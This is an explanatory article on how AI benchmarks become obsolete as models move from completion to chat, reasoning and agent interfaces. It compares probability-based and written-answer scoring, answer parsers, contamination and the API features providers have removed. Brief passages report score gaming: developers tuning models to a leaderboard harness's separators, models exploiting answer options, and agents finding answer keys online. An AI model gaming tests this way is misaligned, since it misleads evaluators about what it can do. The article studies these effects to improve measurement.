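# How AI benchmarks become obsolete when model interfaces change

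## What a benchmark assumes about the model it tests

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Most well-known benchmarks test language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that could come next. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and regulators use them as evidence of what a model can do. The tasks can stay the same for years while developers change how their models work. An old test will usually still run on a new model and produce a score, but that score may no longer reflect what the test's designers set out to measure, or it may be nearly equal for every leading model.

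A single question or problem in a benchmark is an item, and the rule that turns replies into a score is the metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some "phenomenon". In its example, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer short questions in free text, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

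A benchmark also needs software, called a harness or scaffold, to put each item into a prompt, send it to the model and process the response. The survey *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026) separates harnesses that fix the prompts, answer parsers and metrics from harnesses that also give the model a code repository, a browser or an operating system to act on.

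Benchmark designers have to assume an interface, meaning what the model takes in and gives out, and that assumption becomes outdated as interfaces change. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2024) plots prominent benchmarks on a timeline with the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Many of the benchmarks came out before researchers tested models by prompting or chatting with them. Evaluators still run only two of the benchmarks on the timeline as their original papers describe: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

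### One question, four kinds of model

Lambert's lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* uses the example question "Which of the following is the chemical symbol for sodium?" with the options (A) Na, (B) S, (C) N and (D) Ca. The question is far too easy to be useful for comparing current models, but it shows how much the act of "answering" has changed.

A completion model, also called a base model, has learned only to continue text. OpenAI opened its completions interface in June 2020, letting developers send free-form text and get more text back. Such a model often won't answer a bare question, because questions in its training text are not always followed by answers. Evaluators therefore put several solved examples (three to eight or more, in Lambert's account) before the real item, to make an answer the natural continuation. They also often use log-likelihood scoring, in which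 the model writes nothing and the option it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

Biderman and colleagues set out the calculation. Let $x$ be the prompt and let $y$ be one candidate answer, made up of $m$ tokens $y_0, \ldots, y_{m-1}$. The harness joins the two, passes them through the model once, and adds up the log probability of each answer token given the prompt and the answer tokens before it:

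$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

It does this for every option and picks the largest total. Each term is zero or negative, so long answers tend to lose simply for being long. The usual correction divides by length:

$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

Some evaluators divide by the number of bytes in the answer instead, because different models cut the same text into different tokens.

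These choices can determine whether the model's answer is scored as correct. Suppose the correct answer is "Na", and a model gives "N" a probability of 0.35 and "Na" a probability of 0.30, each as a single token. Their total log-probabilities are −1.05 and −1.20, so the harness selects "N" and marks the model wrong. Dividing by the number of tokens changes nothing, since each answer has one. Dividing by the number of bytes leaves "N" at −1.05 but moves the two-byte "Na" to −0.60, so the harness selects "Na" and marks the model correct.

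The harness must also specify the answer string. In the "cloze" form, the prompt stops after the question, and the harness compares the strings "Na", "S", "N" and "Ca". In the MMLU form, the prompt lists the lettered options, and the harness compares the letters. Biderman and colleagues tried both forms with GPT-NeoX-20B, an open completion model, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 72.4% in the cloze form and 26.5% with letters, roughly what guessing would give. They attribute such results to the model's failure to follow the letter format, not to ignorance of the subject. They add that if letters had been the convention from the start, the field might well have concluded that the model's training data was garbage.

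Chat models became dominant in 2023. A chat model is further trained to follow instructions and answer in turns. It takes in a structured conversation, often headed by a system message with standing instructions, and returns a message. OpenAI's July 2023 announcement, *GPT-4 API general availability*, says the company's chat interface launched that March and accounted for 97% of GPT use through the API (the channel by which other software calls the models). OpenAI labelled the completions interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models for it, though it named three replacements for the older completion models. A forum post, *Deprecation notice*, lists 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for all three, and by November they were no longer in OpenAI's table of upcoming shutdowns.

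With a chat model the evaluator can ask about sodium directly, with no solved examples. The reply comes as prose, so the harness needs a parser to find the answer in it. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.evals.answer_parsing* (2025) contains a typical one. Cut down to English, the pattern looks something like this:

`(?i)Answer:[ \t]*([A-D])`

The scoring code searches for "Answer:", skips any spaces or tabs, and captures the next character if it is a letter from A to D, in upper or lower case. If the question asks for sodium's symbol and option A is Na, "Answer: A" scores a point. "Sodium's symbol is Na" is also correct but scores nothing because it doesn't contain "Answer:". "Answer: \*\*A\*\*" scores nothing either, because the asterisks that make the letter bold come before it. The code records "Answer: Definitely Na" as D, the first letter of "Definitely".

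Evaluators often can't go on reading a model's probabilities. In 2023 OpenAI listed log probabilities among the gaps it still had to close in its chat interface, and Biderman and colleagues note that many commercial interfaces hide or restrict them. The written answer is also closer to what users see, and the two scoring methods can give different results for the same model on the same questions.

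A reasoning model is trained to write out its working before it answers. The practice began as a prompting trick, when researchers found that completion models did better at mathematics if the solved examples in their prompts showed intermediate steps. Lambert dates the era of models trained to do this from 2024. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, shows reasoning models' share of that traffic rising steadily from early 2025. A reasoning model takes in the same conversation as a chat model, but much of its output is working. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), thinking made up between 45.8% and 67.6% of the output of the reasoning variant of Google's Gemma, depending on the workload.

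On the sodium item, the model might work through the options (S is sulphur, N is nitrogen, Ca is calcium) and end with "Answer: A", which adds little to plain recall. On an item that needs a calculation, the working is most of what the model has to do, and log-likelihood scoring leaves it out because the harness reads the probability of "A" at the point where the working would have begun. Written scoring can also go wrong, because a length limit set for chat replies can cut the model off before it gives the letter. Chat-era practice was also to sample the answer at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, but Lambert points out that the documentation for the Qwen reasoning models contains an instruction not to do this.

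An agent is a model run in a loop in which it calls tools and sees the results. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, write it as a pair, $\mathcal{A} = \langle \mathcal{M}, \mathcal{H} \rangle$, where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\mathcal{H}$ the harness. The harness determines what the model can observe, which actions it can take, what it carries over between steps and how errors become visible. An agent's input therefore includes much more than a question. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the task specification, the tool interfaces and the starting state of the environment, including the file layout. An agent's output is mostly tool calls, which made up at least 87.8% of the output of Gemma's non-reasoning variant in every workload that *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* covers. Lambert treats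 agents as the current era of evaluation.

An agent can give the symbol for sodium without recalling it from training. It can send the question to a search engine or run a line of code that looks the element up in a table. The harness then records a correct answer, which shows that the system can find a fact.

### What the score stands for

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) asks whether solving Mathematical Olympiad problems captures all components of reasoning, and only those. The sodium item measures more than the intended ability whenever a model needs some other skill to score, such as putting a letter where a parser expects it. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required structured output formats at least some of the time, and they warn that producing these formats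 can itself be hard for models. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. They also found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity.

A benchmark's validity depends on the claim its scores are used to support, as well as on its items. A correct answer from an agent with a search engine is poor evidence that the system knows chemistry. But if the claim is that the system will give a student the right answer, the agent's answer is better evidence than the completion model's probabilities were.

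Comparing two kinds of model on one test takes a further condition, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Roughly, equally able test-takers of different kinds should get the same expected score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the formal version, which the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993. Let $X$ be the score, $\xi$ the underlying ability and $g$ the group a test-taker belongs to. The test is invariant if, for every level of ability $y$,

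$$F(X \mid \xi = y, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. Once you know how able someone is, learning their group should tell you nothing more about how they will score. Psychologists use this to check whether a test is unfair to, say, non-native speakers. Here the groups are kinds of model.

Sühr and colleagues also give a simple linear model of one item, which shows where things go wrong:

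$$X = \alpha + \lambda \xi + \varepsilon$$

Here $\alpha$ is a baseline, $\lambda$ is how strongly the score depends on ability, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The straight line is only an approximation for an item marked right or wrong. In the sodium item, $\xi$ is knowledge of chemistry. If a parser misses one in five of a chat model's correct replies, however much the model knows, both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ shrink by a fifth, and the chat model scores below a completion model that knows as much. If the model has a search engine, $\alpha$ rises towards 1 and $\lambda$ falls towards 0, because nearly every agent gets the point almost regardless of how much chemistry it knows.

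Changing the answer format can affect models unequally and even alter their ranking. This matters because Sühr and colleagues accept that a leaderboard can be useful for ordering models even where it measures no well-defined trait. When Biderman and colleagues switched the harder ARC-Challenge questions from cloze to letters, Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4% and Falcon-7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%. The switch widened the gap between them from 9.9 points to 46.5, with no change to either model. Their order held, but *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a change of format often reversed the ranking of the models it tested. That study covered only three small instruction-tuned models and two datasets, and it measured bias, not knowledge, so it is evidence that reversals happen but gives little indication of how common they are.

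### Three ways of becoming obsolete

People call a benchmark obsolete for reasons that have little to do with one another, and the remedies differ.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so near its ceiling that nobody can reliably tell them apart. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, tells anyone testing frontier models to check for saturation before choosing a benchmark. The ceiling is usually below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes; Lambert puts it at 90–95% for most tests. A question asking for sodium's chemical symbol can work perfectly and still be useless for choosing between leading models, because they all answer it correctly, so the remedy is harder questions. Researchers have built an index to measure how saturated benchmarks are.

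Format mismatch is a gap between the way a test elicits or scores answers and the way the model is built to work. It can lower a score, as with GPT-NeoX and the letters, or raise it, as with the agent that looks up its answers. The questions may still be good even if the harness is out of date, and a new harness can sometimes make them usable again. In the README for its simple-evals library (copied on Ecosyste.ms), for example, OpenAI describes some common prompting methods as "carryovers" from the testing of base models and prefers a plain instruction with room for reasoning.

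In the third case, the task no longer matters. Following Ofir Press, one of the creators of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, El Filali and Bedar ask whether a system that solved the benchmark would make anyone more productive. Fixing real bugs passes this test, but sorting sentences into 19 shades of sentiment and answering multiple-choice medical questions probably don't. Harder items or a better parser won't make such tasks useful. This is the most disputable of the three cases because usefulness depends on who uses the benchmark. El Filali and Bedar note that a developer who changes a training recipe and sees MMLU drop by 20 points has learned something important, whether or not MMLU is useful for ranking products.

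Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. It differs from the three kinds of obsolescence because it depends on the particular model rather than on how well the test fits the models of its day, and it can affect a benchmark in its first week. Contamination and obsolescence often occur together because old benchmarks have had years to spread across the web, and because leaked answers push scores towards the ceiling and make a test look saturated before models have the ability it was meant to measure. Lambert reports that the developers of Tülu 3, an open chat model, found test material from TruthfulQA, HumanEval and MATH in popular open training sets.

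Agents have made it harder to separate legitimate tool use from contamination. An agent that searches for the symbol for sodium is using a tool as its designers intended, but if it finds the benchmark's answer key online, its result is contaminated. NAAIMES lists this among the loopholes evaluators should close, and recommends cutting off internet access where a task doesn't need it.

Protecting a benchmark against one fault does not protect it against others. For *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) had university teachers write 1,500 new questions in graduate-level mathematics so that no model could have seen them in training. They kept the multiple-choice format, with three options per question, because it gives every model a deterministic score and nobody has to interpret free-form answers. The protection against training exposure is strongest before release,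 and the questions are now public. The new questions also still assume the interface that evaluators settled on for completion models.

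## The same questions scored by token probability and by written answer

Raimondi and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring on chat models, so the models never wrote an answer to the new mathematics questions. This is a drawback because people who use a chat model read its text, not its probabilities. Several research groups have recorded both written answers and token probabilities for the same model on the same questions, and the two disagree for many chat models.

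### One LLaMA model, two MMLU scores

People disputed MMLU scores before chat models were involved. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that has since closed. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaderboard showed an MMLU score of 48.8% for LLaMA 65B, while Meta had published 63.7%. In a forum thread titled *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user wrote that they could reproduce Meta's score with Stanford's evaluation harness, HELM, but not the leaderboard's.

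In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face ran three versions of the MMLU code on the same models. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters. HELM took the model's most likely next token from its whole vocabulary and marked the item wrong if that token was not the correct letter. The leaderboard's harness, made by the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of whole answers, including both letter and text. The three versions gave different scores and ranked the models differently. Averaging the three scores put the Falcon model below LLaMA.

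LLaMA 65B was a completion model, so a chatty answering style could not explain the gap. "Log-likelihood scoring" covers several methods, and their scores are not comparable with one another. By May 2024, Stanford researchers had settled on scoring written answers. For *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), they gave every model the same five worked examples per subject and required it to write the letter of its answer.

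### What chat models wrote

Chat models added a new problem, because they often begin a reply with something other than an option letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters by extracting two answers to each question from six chat models, three sizes of Llama 2 and three models from Mistral. One answer was the option letter with the highest probability as the first token of the reply, and the other was the option the model chose in its text. A classifier trained on hand-labelled replies read the text, because simple string matching got only 55% of replies right. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions. The researchers kept 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues and asked each in ten option orders.

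On the survey questions, the first-token answer differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in as few as 13.3% for the largest. On MMLU, the mismatch ranged from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7b to 51.4% for Llama2-7b-Chat. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch on the survey questions for most of them but did not eliminate it. Showing them a sample answer could increase the mismatch. When the sample read "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model chose C about 85% of the time under first-token scoring, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

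Refusals caused some of the mismatch. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, yet first-token scoring recorded an answer to each one, because one of the answer letters always has the highest probability. A model can therefore get a moral-reasoning score on questions it would refuse to answer for users.

Two months later Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, published MMLU scores for four chat models under both methods, with no worked examples and an instruction to give only a single letter:

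| Chat model | Score by first-token probability (%) | Score by written answer (%) | Questions on which the two differ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2 |

(The February paper reported a slightly lower written score for Llama2-7b-Chat, 41.0%.) Gemma ranks last of the four when scored by probability, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, but second when scored by written answer. The score gap also understates how often the two methods disagree. Llama2-7b-Chat's written answer differed from its most probable one on half the questions, but its score changed by only eight points because most of the differences either swapped one wrong answer for another or cancelled out.

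When the researchers shuffled the options, Gemma and both Llama 2 models also changed their written answers less than their first-token choices, while Mistral changed both equally. This counts against one of Raimondi and colleagues' arguments, that the order of options distorts written answers more than it distorts probabilities.

### What a chat template does to a score

A chat template is the fixed wrapping that turns a conversation into the single string of tokens a model receives, with markers that open and close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Developers train chat models on text in this format, so a prompt without the template is an unfamiliar kind of input. But including the template changes where the harness reads the probabilities. A completion prompt about sodium ends with "Answer:", so a letter is the natural next token. Under a chat template, the next token is the first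 word of a reply, which might be "The" or "Sure". In the April experiment, Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:", and the Llama 2 models always began with a space. Reading the probabilities one or two tokens later helped slightly, but the written answers were still more robust.

Harnesses hide the problem because they compare only the permitted options. Let $c$ be the full prompt and $O$ the set of permitted answers, each a single token. The share that the harness assigns to an option $o$ is

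$$\hat{P}(o) = \frac{p(o \mid c)}{\sum_{o' \in O} p(o' \mid c)}$$

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.99 as the first token of its answer, "B" 0.006 and "A" 0.004. The harness ignores the 0.99 and records B as the model's choice, with 60% confidence, even though the model may well have gone on to write "The answer is A".

The denominator, which is the total probability of the permitted answers, is also worth checking. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call it the option mass in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, and treat a median below one half as a sign that the harness is reading probabilities in the wrong place. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice item and asked the model to forecast how many of 100 readers would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, the most likely next token for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was a letter from A to D, because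 the model had started to answer the quoted item. The five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$. The harness still turned their probabilities into a forecast, and across three Qwen3 models those forecasts were no better than chance at identifying the questions that readers got right.

Small errors in a template can do similar damage. For one Mistral model, the template left out a space before the reply, and an answer letter was the most likely token on 46.9% of items. Adding the space cut that to 1.6%. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers have exploited this sensitivity by fine-tuning models to match the separator tokens in the Open LLM Leaderboard's harness, which raises a score without making the model better at the subject.

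A first token can mislead even when it is a permitted letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which a harness records as A. The remedy in the title, prefilling, means that the harness writes the opening of the model's reply, for instance "The correct option is", and reads the probabilities after it. When Guo and colleagues prefilled a suitable opening, the median option mass rose above one half on all nine models they scored. The forecasts of the three Qwen3 models also improved, from an AUC of 0.49 to 0.62. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing.)

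Low option mass suggests that the option probabilities are uninformative, but doesn't prove it. Guo and colleagues also examined a widely used confidence measure, the probability a model assigns to the word "True" after seeing a proposed answer. "True" and "False" together had almost no probability, yet comparing the two still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The only way to find out whether such small probabilities carry information is to check them against known answers.

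*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) helps explain why token probabilities are easier to interpret in completion models. The experiment forced two versions of Google's Gemma4-31B to begin their solutions to grade-school math problems with different first tokens, from the most likely to the twentieth most likely. The completion version's solutions got worse as the forced token became less likely. The chat version put 99.5% of its probability on a single first token, but did about equally well whichever token it had to start with. The forced tokens were opening words, not answer letters, so the result doesn't transfer directly to MMLU. But it suggests that instruction training fixes the way a model starts a reply, and that first-token probabilities then reflect this habit more than what the model knows.

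### Newer models

Llama 2 and the first Gemma are long out of date, and newer models are better at giving a bare letter when asked. For most of them the gap has become small, but for some it is larger than anything Wang and colleagues found. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, scored eight open models both ways on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. The median gap was 2.8 points. The largest was 40.9, for Gemma-4, and there the probability score was the higher one. They also built a repaired harness, with standardised prompts, room for long replies and a language model to read the answers. Four of the eight models show the range of results (the last column averages the five parts of the benchmark):

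| Model | By probability (%) | Written answer, pattern matching (%) | Written answer, repaired harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 86.6 | 45.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6 | 59.2 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| GPT-OSS | 26.7 | 25.5 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.3 | 84.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 |

The four models are within three points of one another in the last column but differ by about 60 points in the other two. GPT-OSS is the most worrying case, because both of the usual methods put it near the 25% expected from guessing. An evaluator who ran both as a cross-check would have found that they agreed and concluded that the model knew nothing about security.

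Berriche and colleagues conclude that neither method is better in general. Their figures seem to favour written answers, provided somebody has checked the harness, because the written scores recovered once the harness worked. But the comparison is uneven, since the probability scores got no equivalent repair and a prefilled opening might have raised them too. Written scoring also fails badly when nobody checks the harness. RedSage-Bench's released code stops a model at the first line break, and Qwen3.6 scored 0.0% with that setting because it produces a line break in its working before it reaches an answer.

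Other recent results are mixed. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared the two methods on several multiple-choice benchmarks and found that likelihood scoring severely lowered average results on all of them. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on 1,800 MMLU questions while telling it to play different people, such as a woman or a refugee. Scores from log-likelihood varied less between these roles than scores from written answers, with an average standard deviation of 0.013 against 0.020. Lower variation makes small differences between runs easier to detect, but a method with consistent scores can still be reading the wrong token.

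### Three safety tests from before chat

Knowledge tests such as MMLU can still be used when scoring moves from token probabilities to written answers, because the subject matter stays the same. Several older safety tests, however, relied entirely on reading token probabilities or having the model continue a piece of text.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. It tested for "imitative falsehoods", errors that a model learns by copying human text. According to OpenAI's summary of the paper, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which was consistent with the idea that they imitated human text more closely. In the main version, models wrote free answers, which people or a specially trained GPT-3 model judged. A multiple-choice version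 allowed quick scoring by log-likelihood, without showing the model the candidate answers together.

With chat models, evaluators usually show all the options and ask for a letter. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the original HELM paper, already describes lettered options and five worked examples, although TruthfulQA's designers meant the test to be given without examples. The prompt in *TriEval* (2026) still requires one letter and nothing else. A model that can compare the options can eliminate some of them without knowing any facts. For "Can water be turned into wine?", one option is that Jesus did it and another is that it can be done. If the first were true, the second would be too, and only one option can be correct, so the first must be wrong.

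Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, combined this kind of elimination with picking the odd one out. They calculated that a simple decision tree using both could answer 79.6% of the questions correctly without seeing them. When they built the tree, using a Gemini model to judge which options implied others or stood out, it got about two thirds right, compared with 22.4% for guessing. The 79.6% figure is probably a little high, because one of the elimination rules contained a logical error.

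The benchmark's creators responded in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* (2025) with a version that has one right and one wrong option per question. They argued that past scores were probably sound because nearly all models did better with two options than with the longer list, whereas models that exploited the longer list should have done better there. But guessing alone gives 50% with two options, which weakens this argument. The new version also still contains the clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model on half of the two-option items with the questions removed, and it chose correctly on 83% of the other half. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) got 68.9% from a simple statistical classifier that used six surface features of the sentences. Both results show that a model can be trained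 to find the clues, but not that an ordinary chat model uses them.

The questions also date from the era of completion models. The designers discarded many draft questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) points out that this model is no longer available, so nobody can produce a fresh set in the same way. The original pattern has also reversed, and TruthfulQA's creators now find that the most capable models often score highest, partly because developers train chat models to be truthful and partly because the questions need background knowledge.

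**CrowS-Pairs.** This test from 2020 consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ in the group they describe, for example a sentence calling women bad drivers and the same sentence about men. Its designers wrote it for models such as BERT, which fill in missing words, and evaluators later adapted it to completion models. The model writes nothing. If $s_i$ is the more stereotyped sentence in pair $i$ and $t_i$ the less stereotyped one, the score is the share of the $N$ pairs in which the model finds the stereotype more probable:

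$$\frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\log P(s_i) > \log P(t_i)\right]$$

An unbiased model should score 50. $P(s_i)$ is hard to interpret for a chat model. Within the assistant's turn, it is the probability that the model would reply with that exact sentence, which is tiny for both sentences in the pair. The evaluator can instead ask which sentence is more accurate, but a chat model can reject both, and the formula doesn't include that outcome.

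Turning a probability test into a written one can also change the result. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) shows mathematically that, when testing whether models use the right pronouns for people, the two methods must sometimes give different results. The probability test always takes the most likely pronoun, while sampled text sometimes contains another, especially when no pronoun clearly dominates. A practical worry is that safety-trained models in studies cited by Biderman and colleagues looked less biased on standard bias benchmarks but amplified biases in realistic settings such as medicine.

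**RealToxicityPrompts**, also from 2020, gives a model about 100,000 sentence openings taken from web pages. The model continues each one 25 times, and an automatic classifier rates the continuations for insults, threats and the like. The test measures how toxic the worst continuation is and how often at least one crosses a threshold. It suited completion models because they continued whatever text they were given. A chat model receives the half-sentence as a message from a user, and it may ask what the user wants or offer to help finish the thought. Such replies are polite, so the model gets a low toxicity score without continuing the sentence. That score still shows how the product treats a user who pastes in half a sentence, but it gives little idea of what the model would write if it did continue.

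### What commercial interfaces no longer allow

Evaluators can still run all three tests as written on an open model, because they control its input format and have access to its probabilities. On a commercial model, they can run only the tests that the provider's interface supports, and providers have been removing the features these tests require.

Some benchmarks are scored from token probabilities, which several model interfaces do not return. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, reports that OpenAI's interface returned the 20 likeliest tokens for GPT-4o, but that Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 offered nothing equivalent. By September 2026 Berriche and colleagues had to leave both of their commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, out of the probability comparison for the same reason. Even GPT-4o's top 20 tokens were enough only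 for tests where the answer is a single letter. CrowS-Pairs and the original multiple-choice TruthfulQA need the probability of whole sentences that the evaluator supplies, but the chat interface gave probabilities only for text the model had written.

Plain continuation is disappearing too. Anthropic calls its Text Completions interface "legacy" and tells developers that future models will not work with it, much as OpenAI did with its own. For a while, prefilling offered a way around this. The developer ends the conversation with an unfinished assistant message, such as "Hello, my name is" in Anthropic's migration guide, and the model continues from there. An evaluator could put a RealToxicityPrompts opening in the same place. According to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog from a company that makes software for building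 agents, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling. Evaluators therefore cannot use the main fix for first-token scoring or the nearest substitute for a completion prompt on those models.

Evaluators have also lost some control over sampling. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a request sets the temperature, or either of two related settings, to anything but the default. RealToxicityPrompts specifies one of those settings, and many chat-era harnesses set the temperature to 0 to make results repeatable. Not every model has this restriction, as Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 still refer to non-default values on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A harness could also force a model to answer by calling a particular tool, such as one that accepts only a letter from A to D, but Anthropic lists forced tool calls as unsupported on Claude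 Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Old code does not always stop when a setting is no longer valid. SecEval, another security benchmark, limits replies to five tokens, but the interface that Berriche and colleagues used for GPT-5.4 rejects limits below 16, so every request failed. The harness saved the error messages as answers, found an occasional letter from A to D in them, and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

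### Completion models still need these tests

Log-likelihood scoring still suits the models it was designed for. Developers train a completion model before turning it into a chat or reasoning model, and they need to know whether the first stage is going well. Wang and colleagues argue for reading the text of chat models, but they accept that probabilities were the appropriate measure for earlier models such as GPT-3, which followed instructions so poorly that their text was hard to interpret. A half-trained model today has the same weakness. If it rambles after a chemistry question, a written-answer test records a failure to answer, even though the model may already give "Na" a higher probability than "S".

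Compute matters as well, since a developer may want to test hundreds of saved versions of a model during one training run. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that scoring a known correct answer takes one pass through the model and comparing several options takes one pass for each, while writing an answer takes one pass for every token. It proposes using the first two methods in place of the third during training. This works only as far as their scores rise and fall with the scores for written answers, which a developer has to confirm for each test.

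Comparisons between completion models also avoid most of the problems described above. Two versions from the same training run have the same interface and neither has learned to open with "Sure", so a difference in their scores is more likely to reflect a difference in knowledge. The evaluator still has to choose the answer format with care, as GPT-NeoX-20B's trouble with lettered options showed. With completion models, CrowS-Pairs and RealToxicityPrompts also still measure what their designers intended, which is how likely the model rates certain sentences and how it continues them. These results describe the completion model, not the assistant later trained from it. On TruthfulQA, for example, completion models score well below chat models that are about equally capable on other tests, and the benchmark's creators attribute the difference to the later stages of training.

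## The same questions with and without answer options

Multiple choice suited completion models because evaluators could score it from token probabilities and had no good way to grade free answers automatically. Chandak and colleagues note that older language models were poor at judging whether a written answer meant the same as a reference answer. But a model scored by probability couldn't work through the options before answering.

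A reasoning model can use the answer options to help it find the answer. Suppose a question asks which value of $x$ satisfies $3^x + 4^x = 5^x$ and offers 1, 2, 3 and 4. The model can try each number until it reaches 2 and finds that 9 + 16 = 25, whereas without the options it would have to solve the equation. On other questions it can rule out absurd options, or notice that its result isn't on the list and look for a mistake. The benchmark gives the same credit in every case, although people who use these models seldom supply a list of possible answers.

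### How much the options add

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured the difference on 15 benchmarks with 27 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o3. The benchmarks included MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. For GSM8K and most of the other tests designed for free answers, they used existing multiple-choice versions whose wrong options came from other models' mistakes. They compared these formats:

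| Format | What the model sees | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | The question | Reasons, then writes an answer |
| Options only | The options, with the question hidden | Reasons, then chooses |
| Question with options | Both together | Reasons, then chooses |
| Reasoning before options | The question, then the options once it has finished reasoning | Chooses a letter at once, if its reasoning can be switched off |
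| "None of the above" | Any format with options, with this phrase replacing one of them | As in that format |

If a question has $k$ options, guessing gets $1/k$ of the answers right. Let $A_{MC}$ be a model's accuracy when it sees the question with options, and $A_{FT}$ its accuracy when it sees the question only. Raman and colleagues define exploitation as

$$E = \left(A_{MC} - \frac{1}{k}\right) - A_{FT} \cdot \frac{k-1}{k}$$

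A hypothetical model that scores 92% with four options and 60% without them has $E = (0.92 - 0.25) - 0.60 \times 0.75 = 0.22$. On 100 questions, a model that knew 60 answers and guessed the other 40 would get about ten of those guesses right, for a total of about 70. The hypothetical model got 92, which is about 22 more than knowledge plus guessing can explain.

"Exploitation" is a strong word for what $E$ measures, because $E$ also rises when a model recognises an answer it couldn't recall, which isn't really cheating, and when the grader rejects a correct free-form answer.

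Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options. Raman and colleagues report that models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without, and that the gap was even larger for reasoning models. The strongest model, o3, doesn't fit this pattern. It scored 77.3% without options, so it can't have gained more than 23 points, and with four options its $E$ could not have exceeded 0.17. Because a high score without options limits $E$, the measure can't show how heavily a very strong model relies on the options. This limit also helps explain why some of the highest $E$ values belonged to small reasoning models, which matched the large ones with options but fell behind without them.

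When a reasoning model is right with answer options but wrong without them, one benign explanation is that it made a small error and then picked the option nearest to its result. This accounted for only about 23% of such cases.

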